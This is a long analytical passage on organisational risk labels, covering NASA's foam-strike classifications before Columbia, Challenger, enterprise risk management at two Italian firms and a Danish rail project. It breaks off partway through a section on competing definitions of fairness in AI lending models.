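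An urgent category also has to include single cases, which statistical classifications can lose without much harm. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, cites the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which puts jobs in "not elsewhere classified" when too few people do them. By that rule, she points out, the prime minister belongs in that category, and a health service that followed it would put rare cases of bubonic plague there too. Something similar happened early in the AIDS epidemic, when doctors associated the disease with gay men. Patients who did not fit, such as people who had received blood transfusions, remained an unclassified puzzle for several years, although their cases were evidence that the disease could spread in other ways.

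## NASA and the foam strikes: two risk labels for one event

NASA's managers chose labels before a launch, and their choice helped determine whether the space shuttle could fly, whereas nurses chose a label to record work they had already decided to do.

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had known since the first shuttle flight, in 1981, that debris hit the vehicle during launch, and it had official labels for the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces those labels through two decades of reviews, logs and emails.

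The crew travelled in the orbiter, a winged craft attached to a large tank of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Foam on the tank kept ice from forming, since falling ice could damage the orbiter. Where struts joined the tank to the orbiter, technicians hand-shaped two thicker pieces of foam, called the left and right bipod ramps. The orbiter's main protection from the heat of re-entry was fragile tiles on its underside and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tougher material, on the front edges of its wings.

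NASA's design rules allowed almost no debris to come off the tank, so designers built the heat protection to withstand only trivial impacts. On Columbia's first flight, the tank shed more than the rules allowed, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear Columbia to fly if they had known what the tank would shed. But Columbia came back safely, and so did later shuttles that lost foam.

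### Four labels and what they allowed

NASA had written definitions for all four of the labels that matter here.

| Label | Written definition | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| In family | A reportable problem that NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" | Staff could treat the problem as familiar. Managers could also approve out-of-limits performance as in family if it had happened before. |
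| Out of family | Performance outside the expected range, or something NASA had not experienced before | The contractor that ran the shuttle had to bring in NASA's engineers for a joint analysis. |
| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that NASA could not completely eliminate, from circumstances it considered "unlikely to reoccur" | The shuttle could fly with the threat. |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood threat that posed no danger to crew or vehicle | The shuttle could fly, and any damage was a matter for maintenance. |

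"In family" and "out of family" describe whether NASA has seen a problem before, but a familiar problem can still destroy a shuttle. "Accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue" describe danger, and they contradict each other, because the first means there is a threat to the mission and the second means there isn't. The shuttle could fly under either label, so two offices could act the same way for years without noticing that they disagreed about the danger.

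NASA also had two ways of assigning follow-up work. An "In-Flight Anomaly" required a named part of NASA to resolve the problem before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the crew or vehicle. An "action" was a task whose due date could fall after the next launch.

### One piece of foam, two verdicts

In June 1992, on flight STS-50, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches broke off the left bipod ramp of Columbia's external tank and caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history up to then. Two offices each opened an In-Flight Anomaly. The Integration Office in Houston, which looked at how the shuttle's parts affected one another, closed its anomaly two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The External Tank Project in Alabama closed the other, saying foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

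The offices may have chosen different labels because they were responsible for different parts of the shuttle. The tank still worked after losing some foam, and the damage was to the orbiter, which another office managed. The shuttle flew again without agreement on whether foam was dangerous.

After two flights in 1993, staff closed foam anomalies partly by noting that the debris was "in-family". Each safe landing after foam came off added another case to NASA's experience, which made the label easier to apply the next time. The Board compares that experience to an elastic waistband, which stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design.

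The labels could lead to engineering changes. After a flight in November 1997, inspectors counted 308 hits on Columbia, 109 of them larger than an inch. Analysts compared the damage with statistics from 71 similar flights and called it "out-of-family". NASA then spent nine missions thinning the foam on one part of the tank and drilling vent holes in it, and closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". But that level was roughly the same as on earlier flights, which had also broken the design rule. People who judge a problem against past performance tend to stop working on it once it returns to its earlier level.

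### From an anomaly to an action

On 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches from its left bipod ramp. The foam hit one of the booster rockets and left a dent three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew about. This time a committee chaired by the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, assigned an action instead, telling the tank project to find the root cause and propose a fix by 5 December. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch before then, on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight, STS-107.

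On 31 October managers met to decide whether STS-113 was ready to fly. Jerry Smelser, who ran the tank project, stated in two slides that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue", that the ramp's design had not changed, that workers with over 20 years' experience had applied the foam, and that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". But the design had changed, and the workers' experience was no reason to expect the foam to stay on, since it had just come off. Even if the risk had not increased, it could still have been too high.

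NASA's top safety official, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank project's reasoning. An engineering manager later recalled that the project's staff were "severely wire brushed" for saying that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. Those at the meeting settled on "accepted risk", which was a better description because foam could damage the orbiter. But NASA changed nothing on the next two tanks, and nobody updated the hazard report that the label was based on.

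When managers reviewed Columbia's readiness for STS-107, their documents did not discuss the foam loss from Atlantis. The rules required a discussion of In-Flight Anomalies, but in October the loss had been classified only as an action. That classification kept an unexplained failure off the review's agenda.

### Was another loss "unlikely to reoccur"?

"Accepted risk" was the wrong label by its own definition, which requires NASA to know the circumstances fully. NASA had just asked the tank project to find out why the foam had come off, so the mistake was visible at the time.

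The other condition, that the circumstances be "unlikely to reoccur", is harder to test because the definition gives no probability or period. Ten flights is a reasonable period, since NASA needed to launch ten in less than 16 months to meet its schedule for the International Space Station. If the chance of losing bipod foam is *p* on each flight, and one flight doesn't affect another, the chance of ten flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

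| Basis for the estimate | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of ten flights without one |
|---|---|---|
| NASA safety office's figure in 2002 | 1% | 90% |
| Three cases on the briefing slide, in 112 flights | 2.7% | 76% |
| Four losses known by October 2002, in 71 flights with usable images | 5.6% | 56% |
| Seven losses found by the Board, in 72 flights with usable images | 9.7% | 36% |

The safety office's report gave a 99% probability that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The office used only the 61 flights since the last loss they knew of, which excluded the three earlier losses. They also treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one shed any. One loss from two ramps over 61 flights is 1 in 122, or 0.8%, which may be where the 99% came from.

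Managers in 2002 could not have known about all seven losses. Two had gone unnoticed in NASA's own pictures until the Board asked for a review, and the seventh was the strike on Columbia itself. Leaving out Columbia gives six losses in 71 flights, or a 59% chance of at least one loss in ten flights. But managers could have calculated the risk from the four losses NASA already knew about, counting only flights with usable pictures. They would have found a 44% chance of at least one more loss in ten flights, which is hard to call unlikely. The briefing slide made losses look rarer by including flights with no usable pictures, as if no foam had come off on those flights.

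None of the six earlier foam losses had killed anyone, so a manager who knew the true rate of foam loss might still have accepted the risk. But the manager would have needed evidence that a large piece of foam could not break the wing, and NASA had never tested what bipod foam would do to the wing's front edge.

An AI company that labels a known failure an "accepted risk" could avoid part of this problem by writing down how often it expects the failure to happen, the period that estimate covers, and how many failures would make it withdraw the label. Without those numbers, it could mistake a run of good luck for evidence that the risk is acceptable.

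### The label in flight

Photo analysts spotted the strike on Columbia the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an orbiter so late in its climb, and no camera had recorded the impact clearly. Their chair, Bob Page, asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could take.

The contractor, United Space Alliance, classified the strike as "out of family", which triggered only part of the required response. Engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the damage. Under NASA's procedures, the group should also have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and managers responsible for its work. It never did, so the engineers had a deadline but hardly any guidance.

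Meanwhile, other people began to treat the strike as familiar. Someone wrote in a log on 20 January that the debris was similar in size to the piece Atlantis had lost. This comparison left out an important difference, that the earlier piece had hit a booster and this one a wing. By 22 January a safety manager in Houston had heard that the strike was "in-family". The strike now had two opposite labels, and apparently nobody had formally decided to change the first.

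Two more requests for pictures followed on 21 January, one from a United Space Alliance manager and one from Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team. Rocha asked by email whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. The next morning the Defense Department began to prepare, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no, but she had not asked the engineers analysing the strike.

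These engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures. When investigators later asked what this meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They needed pictures to show how serious the damage was, but had to show that it was serious before they could get any.

Their other tool was Crater, a formula that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the tests with small debris and did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. The engineers made a similar judgement about the carbon panels, using a formula tested on ice.

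On 24 January the team reported that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, but stressed that it did not know exactly where the foam had hit. Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, passed this on to Ham's meeting without the team's charts, and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning repairs between flights, and McCormack said yes. The official minutes left out the discussion.

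NASA defines "no safety-of-flight issue" as a threat that staff understand and know to be harmless. The engineers knew only that they had not found a danger. They could honestly accept the label in that weaker sense while managers took it as proof that Columbia was safe. On 27 January a manager asked a group of engineers whether they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue, and all of them did, although most structural engineers in Houston still wanted pictures.

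NASA might have saved the crew if it had taken the pictures, though it had little time. It later calculated that it could have launched Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia ran out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from its air. The Board called a rescue "challenging but feasible", but managers would have had to confirm severe damage before 22 January, the day NASA cancelled the pictures. Only Page's request for pictures, on 17 January, left them much time before that date.

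### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

NASA had also kept flying despite known damage before it lost the shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. Boosters from earlier flights had come back with eroded O-rings.

The joint had risk labels too. NASA ranked the shuttle's parts by what would happen if they failed, and the most serious label it gave the joint was Criticality 1. According to the Board, NASA later lowered this to Criticality 1-R, for "redundant", because staff expected a second O-ring to hold if the first failed. In the month before the accident, NASA marked the problem with the joint as closed in its reporting system. Staff could also use a waiver, a formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement. The presidential commission that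 investigated Challenger found that flights had continued despite the erosion, and that the system for tracking anomalies had no record of waivers or launch constraints.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who published a book on Challenger in 1996 and later worked on the Columbia investigation, compares the two accidents in *System Effects*. Her best-known idea is the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the rules or the design as normal. It starts when engineers find something the design forbids, analyse it and decide that the shuttle can tolerate it. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their analysis. A slightly worse case then looks like a small step from one they have already accepted, and newcomers learn that this is how things are done.

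Vaughan explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Some were mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one. Others became so routine that they seemed to show the shuttle working as expected. Some came from conditions that people thought would not return. In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas got past its first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to recur in Florida, but a year later NASA launched Challenger in the cold.

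She argues that nobody further up stopped the flights because of *structural secrecy*, her term for the way an organisation's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. NASA's leaders knew about the O-rings and the foam, but they depended on the project teams for analysis. Each level of review received a shorter version of the conclusions from the level below and mostly approved it. Safety staff had little money or authority to run their own tests.

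In this account, engineers and managers mostly agreed that flying was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board replies that a person playing Russian roulette knows they might die, whereas NASA's staff thought each launch decision was sound. This was a shared error, and a better definition of "acceptable risk" would not have fixed it unless it had also led someone to test the joint.

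The agreement did break down on the eve of the Challenger launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's booster manager challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers after one executive told a colleague to put on his "management hat". One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, said he had no data to quantify the danger but knew the cold was "away from goodness". The engineers and managers disagreed openly, and the engineers lost because NASA asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

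NASA introduced the labels "in family" and "out of family" after this accident so that unusual problems would get more attention. Familiar problems, which by then included foam strikes, got less attention as a result.

### Shared error or hidden disagreement

Before Columbia's launch, shared error explains NASA's handling of foam better than hidden disagreement does. The Board found no trail of memos showing growing alarm about foam like the one about the O-rings. The two offices that used different labels in 1992 both accepted that the shuttle could fly. When the difference came up at a meeting in October 2002, participants discussed it openly and chose one label, and the launch went ahead. If everyone had used "accepted risk" from the start, NASA would probably have flown the same tanks. Vaughan supports this reading, but she worked on the Board's staff, so her support is not fully independent.

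Hidden disagreement mattered more once Columbia was in orbit. "In family", "requirement" and "no safety-of-flight issue" meant different things to different people, and the differences affected what they did. Some engineers thought managers had considered and rejected their request for pictures, when the refusal was partly a response to an earlier request from the photo analysts. Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted pictures. Dombrowski, writing about the language in the official Columbia report, similarly argues that many of the people involved took the shuttle's technical terms to be definite when they were not.

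Even the worried engineers partly misjudged the danger. They concentrated on the tiles, partly because people at NASA had long believed that foam could not damage the carbon panels. Two landing-gear specialists worried about burst tyres and a crash landing, but did not consider that Columbia might break up during re-entry.

Some of the disagreement was open. On 22 January Ham asked colleagues whether they could say that foam would never cause "safety of flight" damage. Lambert Austin, who ran the Integration Office, answered "NO" and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Ham therefore had a clear written warning, and a misunderstanding about labels cannot explain this part of the disagreement.

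### Schedule, rank and words

Many of these decisions make more sense as responses to the schedule. NASA had promised to launch a major section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. STS-113 had to bring home a station crew who were close to their 180-day limit in orbit. Classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly could have delayed that flight, but managers assigned an action instead, which did not delay it. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many employees described it, and the Board believed the employees. The Board said only that the schedule "may" have influenced the foam decision.

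Ham's emails support this explanation. On 21 January she reread the case for flying after the foam loss from Atlantis and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted it and had not objected. She was also due to help manage the next launch, and most of her questions about foam concerned whether that flight could go ahead. The label had let flights continue even though she did not think the reasoning was good.

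Rank also mattered. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible", then printed it out but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other engineers feared ridicule. O'Connor, the safety chief, left the decision to the shuttle's managers. It is hard to test whether NASA's culture explains all this, and in *NASA Cultures* La Porte calls organisational culture a "slippery concept".

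The stricter label, In-Flight Anomaly, might not have helped much either. NASA had closed earlier foam anomalies by repairing tiles or declaring the foam harmless, and in 1992 it launched a shuttle while one was still open. The formal rule required a resolution, but launches continued without one, which is an example of decoupling. Still, the label would have put the foam on the agenda for Columbia's review. Somebody there might have asked why it kept coming off, though nobody can know whether they would have delayed the flight.

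The schedule gave managers a reason to keep flying, and the labels let them do so without breaking a rule. The schedule and the chain of command probably did more harm than the labels. A participant in the investigation later recalled in The Space Review that some colleagues found the "in family" jargon "sloppy and prone to misuse". He vaguely remembered somebody wanting to recommend a ban. He thought the chairman, Hal Gehman, had refused because it was not the investigators' place to tell NASA what language to use, and they told NASA to practise engineering rigour instead.

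Gehman had a point, since a new word for foam would not have shown anyone what it could do to a wing. The Board recommended making pictures of every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. Engineers would then get them without having to prove a "mandatory" need, whether a strike was labelled in family or out of family.

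## Two companies in Italy and their lists of business risks

NASA's labels dealt with one kind of event at a time, but large companies often want to compare all their risks, from an explosion at a plant to a bad acquisition. *Enterprise risk management* is a company-wide process for listing, rating and reporting all kinds of risk in one format. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five US-based accounting and finance associations sponsor, published a widely used framework for it in 2004. COSO wanted companies to use the process when they set strategy, keep their risks within limits they had chosen, and gain reasonable assurance of meeting their objectives.

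Arena and colleagues followed two companies that attempted this in very different ways. One, given the pseudonym "Alpha", had about 3,000 employees and sold electricity and gas. The other, "Omega", had about 2,500 and was the Italian subsidiary of an international engineering group. The researchers interviewed managers in several rounds between 2004 and 2011, for up to two and a half hours at a time, read internal documents and attended company presentations. They list 12 interviewees at each company, only three of whom worked in business units, so their evidence is stronger on the people who ran the risk process than on those who ran the plants.

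### Alpha's common language

Alpha's profits were becoming less predictable. European law had opened its market to competition, and the company was getting more involved in oil and gas exploration abroad. In 2006 it set up a 20-person Risk Office. A manager there, who had done similar work at another energy company, rebuilt an earlier catalogue of risks based on COSO's framework.

By 2010 the new catalogue had about 80 categories, including political risks, commercial partnerships and the weather. On its website, Alpha called it "a common language" for identifying, assessing, controlling and reporting the company's main risks.

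Managers described each risk on a standard spreadsheet, the risk sheet. They rated its impact, its likelihood and its level of control, meaning how much Alpha had already done to reduce it. They could also record the assumptions behind those ratings. The sheet had other boxes for the causes, the person responsible and the reason the risk deserved priority. The risk's category, one of the 80, went in the top right corner.

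Alpha also had 25 contact people, one for each business unit and central department, who helped managers with the paperwork. None had a qualification in risk management. The Risk Office chose people who already coordinated something else, such as planning or health and safety, because it wanted departments to work together more.

### From 200 sheets to 17 risks

Suppose one of Alpha's business units worries that a new energy law will cut its revenue. The unit's contact person helps its director fill in a sheet about the risk and file it under legislative and regulatory risks. The director then includes the risk among the seven or eight priorities on the unit's *risk map*, a chart that shows how serious each risk is and how well the company controls it. The sheet and the map go to the Risk Office.

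In 2010 the Risk Office received about 200 sheets. The risk manager said that the sheets could look very different at first sight, and that the categories showed which ones staff might be able to merge. If four units had each filed a regulatory risk, for example, staff could check whether all four were worried about the same law and, if so, combine their sheets. Staff did this by hand, and it took up most of their time.

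When drafts of the budget and business plan were ready in July, the Risk Office helped Alpha's three top managers choose the final list. A risk with a large short-term cost could go on a map for the budget, and one with slower effects that were harder to quantify could go on a map for the business plan. The business plan's map had 17 items in 2010. Both maps went to the board in November with the financial plans.

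This was an achievement, because directors could read 17 items but would probably not have read 200 sheets. From 2008, Alpha also used the catalogue's headings to describe its main risks in its annual reports.

The Risk Office's statistics are less convincing. The number of risks rose from 114 to 156 to 204, then levelled off at 202. The risk manager also pointed to a "reasonable turnover" of new and closed risks. These figures showed that people were still filling in sheets. But if 25 departments each report about eight priorities, the total will settle near 200 however dangerous the business becomes.

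The study did not measure whether Alpha's departments understood the categories in the same way. Alpha could have checked this with little effort by asking two contact persons to classify the same 50 sheets separately and measuring their agreement with kappa. Without such a check, merging sheets by category could combine different problems or leave one problem under two headings.

Many managers saw little use in the process. One senior manager said that top managers "might live well without ERM" because the main risks were obvious, and that colleagues already discussed one of them "all day at the coffee machine". Another told the researchers by email that he did not use the process and had nothing to say about it. A former contact person described colouring a unit's data in the unit's official light blue so that top managers would recognise it, and insisted that this wasn't silly. Even the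 risk manager called the process an "integrative methodology, but not a managerial tool".

The complaint about obvious risks is a little unfair, because risks that are obvious to staff may not be obvious to board members. But it suggests that the common language mainly served to pass information upwards, and that the people who supplied the information got little back.

### A catastrophe that scores like a nuisance

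Alpha used one of the two axes on its risk map for the level of control. The risk manager liked this because it added information and strengthened links with other departments, such as internal audit. But it left only one axis for both impact and likelihood, so Alpha merged them into a single "level of risk". The risk manager admitted that "from this map we tend to lose sight of extreme risks".

Some invented scores show why. Suppose managers rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 9 and multiply the two.

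| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at a power plant | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Late delivery of spare parts | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Loss of several large customers | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The explosion gets the same score as the late spare parts. The highest possible score is 81, but a risk with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 9, however many people it would kill. One of Alpha's managers said that only risks in the top right quadrant of the map went to the executive committee, so a low score could keep the explosion off the committee's list.

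Multiplying also treats the scores as amounts when they are only ranks. Suppose an impact of 3 stands for a loss of €1 million and an impact of 9 for €1 billion, while a likelihood of 1 means a 1% chance each year and a likelihood of 3 means 10%. The explosion would then cost an average of €10 million a year (€1 billion × 0.01), a hundred times the €100,000 (€1 million × 0.1) for the spare parts, even though the two risks have the same score.

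Using actual money would fix only that part of the problem. A 1% chance of losing €1 billion and a 50% chance of losing €20 million both cost €10 million a year on average. A company with €200 million in reserve could absorb the smaller loss several years in a row, but the larger one would ruin it.

COSO has since published much the same criticism in *From Guidance to Action*, by Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026). They object that multiplying likelihood by impact approximates the expected loss, while many board decisions depend on unlikely extremes. They add that nobody wants to own a high score, so teams negotiate the numbers down until the risk leaves the worst corner of the map. The map then looks better although the danger is the same. They blame the way companies apply COSO's framework more than the framework itself, as one might expect in a paper that COSO commissioned.

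Alpha's risk sheets still recorded impact and likelihood separately, so anyone who checked the explosion's sheet could see how bad it would be. The map omitted this information. Alpha could have kept it by showing the board every risk with an impact of 8 or 9, whatever its likelihood.

Instead, it left extreme events to the individual plants, which the risk manager said had fairly advanced safety procedures. Changes in energy prices also had a separate process, because managers needed frequent reports on them and could measure them in money. One director thought the company-wide ratings, by contrast, rested on "sentiment". Both arrangements were sensible, but extreme events and energy prices were still in the catalogue of 80 categories, where in practice they became residual categories, dealt with elsewhere. A director who assumed that the map covered everything in the catalogue would have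 been wrong about two risks that matter to any energy company.

### Omega's strict definition

Omega put its risk process in the finance department and used a much shorter list of a few broad areas, such as operations and human resources. Omega was also stricter about what counted as a risk. Managers had to show that an event could make results differ from what the company expected, and name its cause and effects. Under the guidelines, they first had to state what operating profit they expected and how reliable that forecast was.

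"Global competition" was therefore too vague. A manager had to say where the new competitors would come from, which market they would enter, why they could compete and what Omega would lose. An acceptable version might be "firms from emerging markets could enter the lighting market with lower costs and take some of Omega's share". Two people could still disagree about how likely this was, but they would be discussing the same event.

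They did so in workshops run by specially trained finance staff. Omega held these at least every quarter and whenever something important changed, such as the arrival of a new client. One manager said that listening to other people sometimes made a problem look different, or raised issues that had not seemed significant at first. Omega's chief risk officer let business units record their risks in different software as long as they expressed each risk as an effect on profit, whereas Alpha had standardised the form.

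Omega also encouraged units to put a risk in their budget forecasts if it was more than 75% likely, or more than 50% likely with a significant impact. Staff applied these thresholds flexibly after discussing the details. One of them explained why they did not simply multiply impact by likelihood. If Omega has a 30% chance of losing an order worth 100, the expected loss is 30, but Omega will lose either 100 or nothing, so staff looked at the best and worst cases.

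This avoided the fault in Alpha's map, although a 1% chance of an explosion would still not meet either of Omega's thresholds. That is reasonable for a budget, since nobody should plan this year's spending around an accident they expect once a century. But somebody still has to prepare for the accident, and a process built around the budget is unlikely to prompt them to do so.

Omega's staff had good reasons to take its definition seriously. A large part of managers' bonuses depended on meeting the parent company's targets. When the finance team found extra revenue, it could put some in a reserve to cover shortfalls elsewhere. This let the team give the parent company "nice" surprises, in the words of the controller, who headed the department. The chief risk officer also used the reported risks to challenge business units' plans, and sometimes concluded that a unit was "telling a lie". This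 may have made units careful about what they admitted.

Even so, Omega's managers came closer to shared meaning than Alpha's did. They had one test for which events counted, a rough threshold and a known consequence, and they met often enough to notice when they were talking about different things.

### What Omega left out

Omega's guidelines explicitly excluded compliance and internal controls from the process, even though the process grew out of a reorganisation that the parent company ordered in 2003 after a bribery scandal. The parent later pleaded guilty to breaking anti-corruption laws to win contracts in several countries.

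Defining risk in terms of profit is a poor way to catch bribery. A bribe that wins a contract improves the results until a prosecutor finds it, so a manager looking for threats to the forecast might see nothing wrong. Arena and colleagues do not say that Omega's process allowed the bribes, and other departments may have been responsible for preventing them. But after the scandal the parent company wanted visible proof of control, and the workshops provided little because discussions of risk had become hard to tell apart from ordinary budgeting.

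Omega then moved towards Alpha's approach. A new department for risk and internal control introduced a longer list of categories, which it called "a common risk language", and used the same headings for the rules that staff had to follow. Questionnaires on the company's intranet replaced the workshops, partly because they left a record that auditors could check. The chief risk officer took charge of the department. The controller was left with two staff and said they had become "ectoplasms". The old process remained only as a blank sheet in a monthly report where managers could explain unexpected results.

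Palermo (2018), one of the researchers, writes in *The dynamics of (dis)integration in enterprise risk management* that Omega's new process, like Alpha's, "quickly loses managerial relevance". Omega's record of its risks had improved, but the conversations that made it useful to managers had stopped.

The researchers conclude that every attempt to integrate risk management leaves something out, and that these omissions later create pressure for change. Both companies fit this pattern, but Omega changed on its parent's orders after a prosecution, and might have kept its workshops without the scandal. The companies also differed in industry and ownership, so the length of their lists may not explain the different results. The study did not measure whether either process prevented losses.

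### Ceremony or a limited report

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them. They used this to explain decoupling, the gap between those procedures and daily work. *The organizational dynamics of Enterprise Risk Management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Azzone, 2010) applies the idea to risk processes. It suggests that when managers keep trusting their older methods, a new process can become an add-on for satisfying regulators and auditors. Outside interest also came from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which in 2007 proposed to consider enterprise risk management when it rated companies' credit.

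Some of what happened at Alpha looks like ceremony, since managers prepared documents that they did not use and the Risk Office counted them. Later research separates two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice* decoupling, people do not follow the official procedure. In *means–ends* decoupling, they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose. Alpha's departments filled in their sheets every year, so whether this was means–ends decoupling depends on what the sheets were for. They gave the board and investors a yearly overview but did little to help anyone run a business unit.

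Alpha's process therefore seems better described as a reporting tool with a limited purpose than as an empty ceremony. Alpha's mistake was to advertise it as more than that. The same limitation still seems common. In the survey that Luttenton and colleagues report, 54% of programmes were seen as mainly a compliance or assurance function and 28% as a strategic partner. Only 7% were fully integrated into strategic decisions.

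Alpha's risk manager knew that the map did not show extreme events properly. If the directors also knew this and got separate reports from the plants, the omission was harmless and the map helped them coordinate. If they thought the map showed everything that could ruin the company, the term "priority risk" hid a disagreement about what it meant. The researchers list no board members among their interviewees at Alpha, so the study can't settle which was the case.

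Companies may be able to close these gaps. Jemaa (2022), in *Recoupling Work Beyond COSO*, followed one organisation whose risk specialists worked on both kinds of decoupling. They brought formal procedures and actual practice back together (*recoupling*) by changing how people talked about risk, changing the tools and building relationships with colleagues. Jemaa presents the case as evidence against the view that enterprise risk management always falls short of its ideal in practice. One success is enough to refute that view, but it is weak evidence of how often companies succeed. A company that matches the profession's ideal may also still have missed its worst dangers.

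Jabbour, Cullen and Crawford (2025), in *Enterprise risk management*, likewise found that the process at a large UK insurer depended on other professionals as well as risk managers, and on building trust between them. Alpha's contact persons could have helped with this, but they mainly helped people complete the forms, and discussing particular problems with the business units was not a central part of Alpha's process.

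### Risks that did not fit the form

Somebody else at least managed Alpha's risks from extreme events and energy prices. It is more worrying when people drop a risk from the official list. Themsen and Skærbæk (2018), in *The performativity of risk management frameworks and technologies*, studied this in a very large construction project. They call an uncertainty *pure* if the project accepted it as a risk and *impure* if the project excluded it after disagreement. The official framework, its charts and the risk consultants determined which uncertainties could go on the list. The researchers found that leaving out the impure risks gave people a "false sense of security" about whether the project would meet its objectives.

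*Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes* (Themsen, 2014), which contains an earlier version of the research, identifies the project as the replacement of Denmark's railway signals. The Danish government required a comprehensive risk process because big projects often exceed their budgets. Research that influenced the government had found that nine in ten large transport projects went over budget, and that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. The government did not specify how the process should work, and the signalling project was the first to test it.

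Project managers wanted the risk figures to help them think, so they more or less did not care if the figures rose. The finance ministry and the national auditors saw a rise as a sign that the project was less certain to meet its objectives. Both readings make sense, because a higher figure can mean that the danger has grown or that somebody has looked harder for it. If finding more risks gets managers into trouble with the ministry, though, they have a reason to stop looking.

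People on the project thought some of the excluded uncertainties were relevant, and these continued to matter in practice. Anyone who read the official list would have seen agreement, because the disputed items were no longer on it. This is a single project, but the same thing could easily happen at an AI company whose form requires a probability for every risk. An engineer worried about a new kind of failure may have no honest number to enter. The company could still put the worry on a separate list, with the reason for excluding it from the main one and the name of the person who will keep monitoring it.

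## AI product teams and the word "fairness"

A team can calculate several numbers for fairness, and they may support opposite conclusions. A new kind of failure, by contrast, can be hard to put on a risk form because nobody has a reliable number for it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI products, and named fairness testing as one of the three tasks these studies explored most often.

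### What four disciplines mean by it

In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) compared how philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists use the word "fairness". They drew on these fields' literature and on meetings where they had seen the word cause confusion. Their paper therefore maps the possible meanings but doesn't record what company staff say.

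Philosophers often connect fairness with what is morally right, but they disagree about what makes an action right. A utilitarian adds up the good and bad consequences for everyone, while a follower of Kant asks whether the action respects a duty. John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their place in it.

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of unfair discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral-looking rule that falls more heavily on a protected group, unless the rule serves a legitimate business need that no less harmful rule could reasonably meet. A lender that judged applicants by ZIP code could cause disparate impact without asking about ethnicity, because some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular areas. Lawyers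 also call a procedure fair when it lets people see and challenge the evidence about them. An accurate credit score could fail that test if nobody can explain it to a rejected applicant.

Social scientists study institutions and power. Many of them regard race as socially constructed, so they doubt that an engineer can remove it from a decision by deleting a column of data.

Computer scientists need a property they can test. Under *individual fairness*, a system treats similar people similarly. Under *group fairness*, some statistic is the same for every group. The simplest version is demographic parity, where the system accepts the same share of each group. Mulligan and colleagues show that a model can satisfy demographic parity while ignoring women's qualifications. Suppose it accepts 80% of men after assessing them, but for each woman it picks a random number from 1 to 10 and rejects her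 if the number is 9 or 10. It accepts 80% of both groups, but a lawyer would probably call the different procedures disparate treatment.

### One test report, two verdicts

These differences go beyond wording. Suppose the bank tests its loan-scoring system on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The system flags applicants it predicts will default, and the bank rejects everyone flagged. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The example assumes the bank knows who would have defaulted, which is hard to know about people it turned down.

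| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the system | 400 | 160 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by the system | 100 | 40 |
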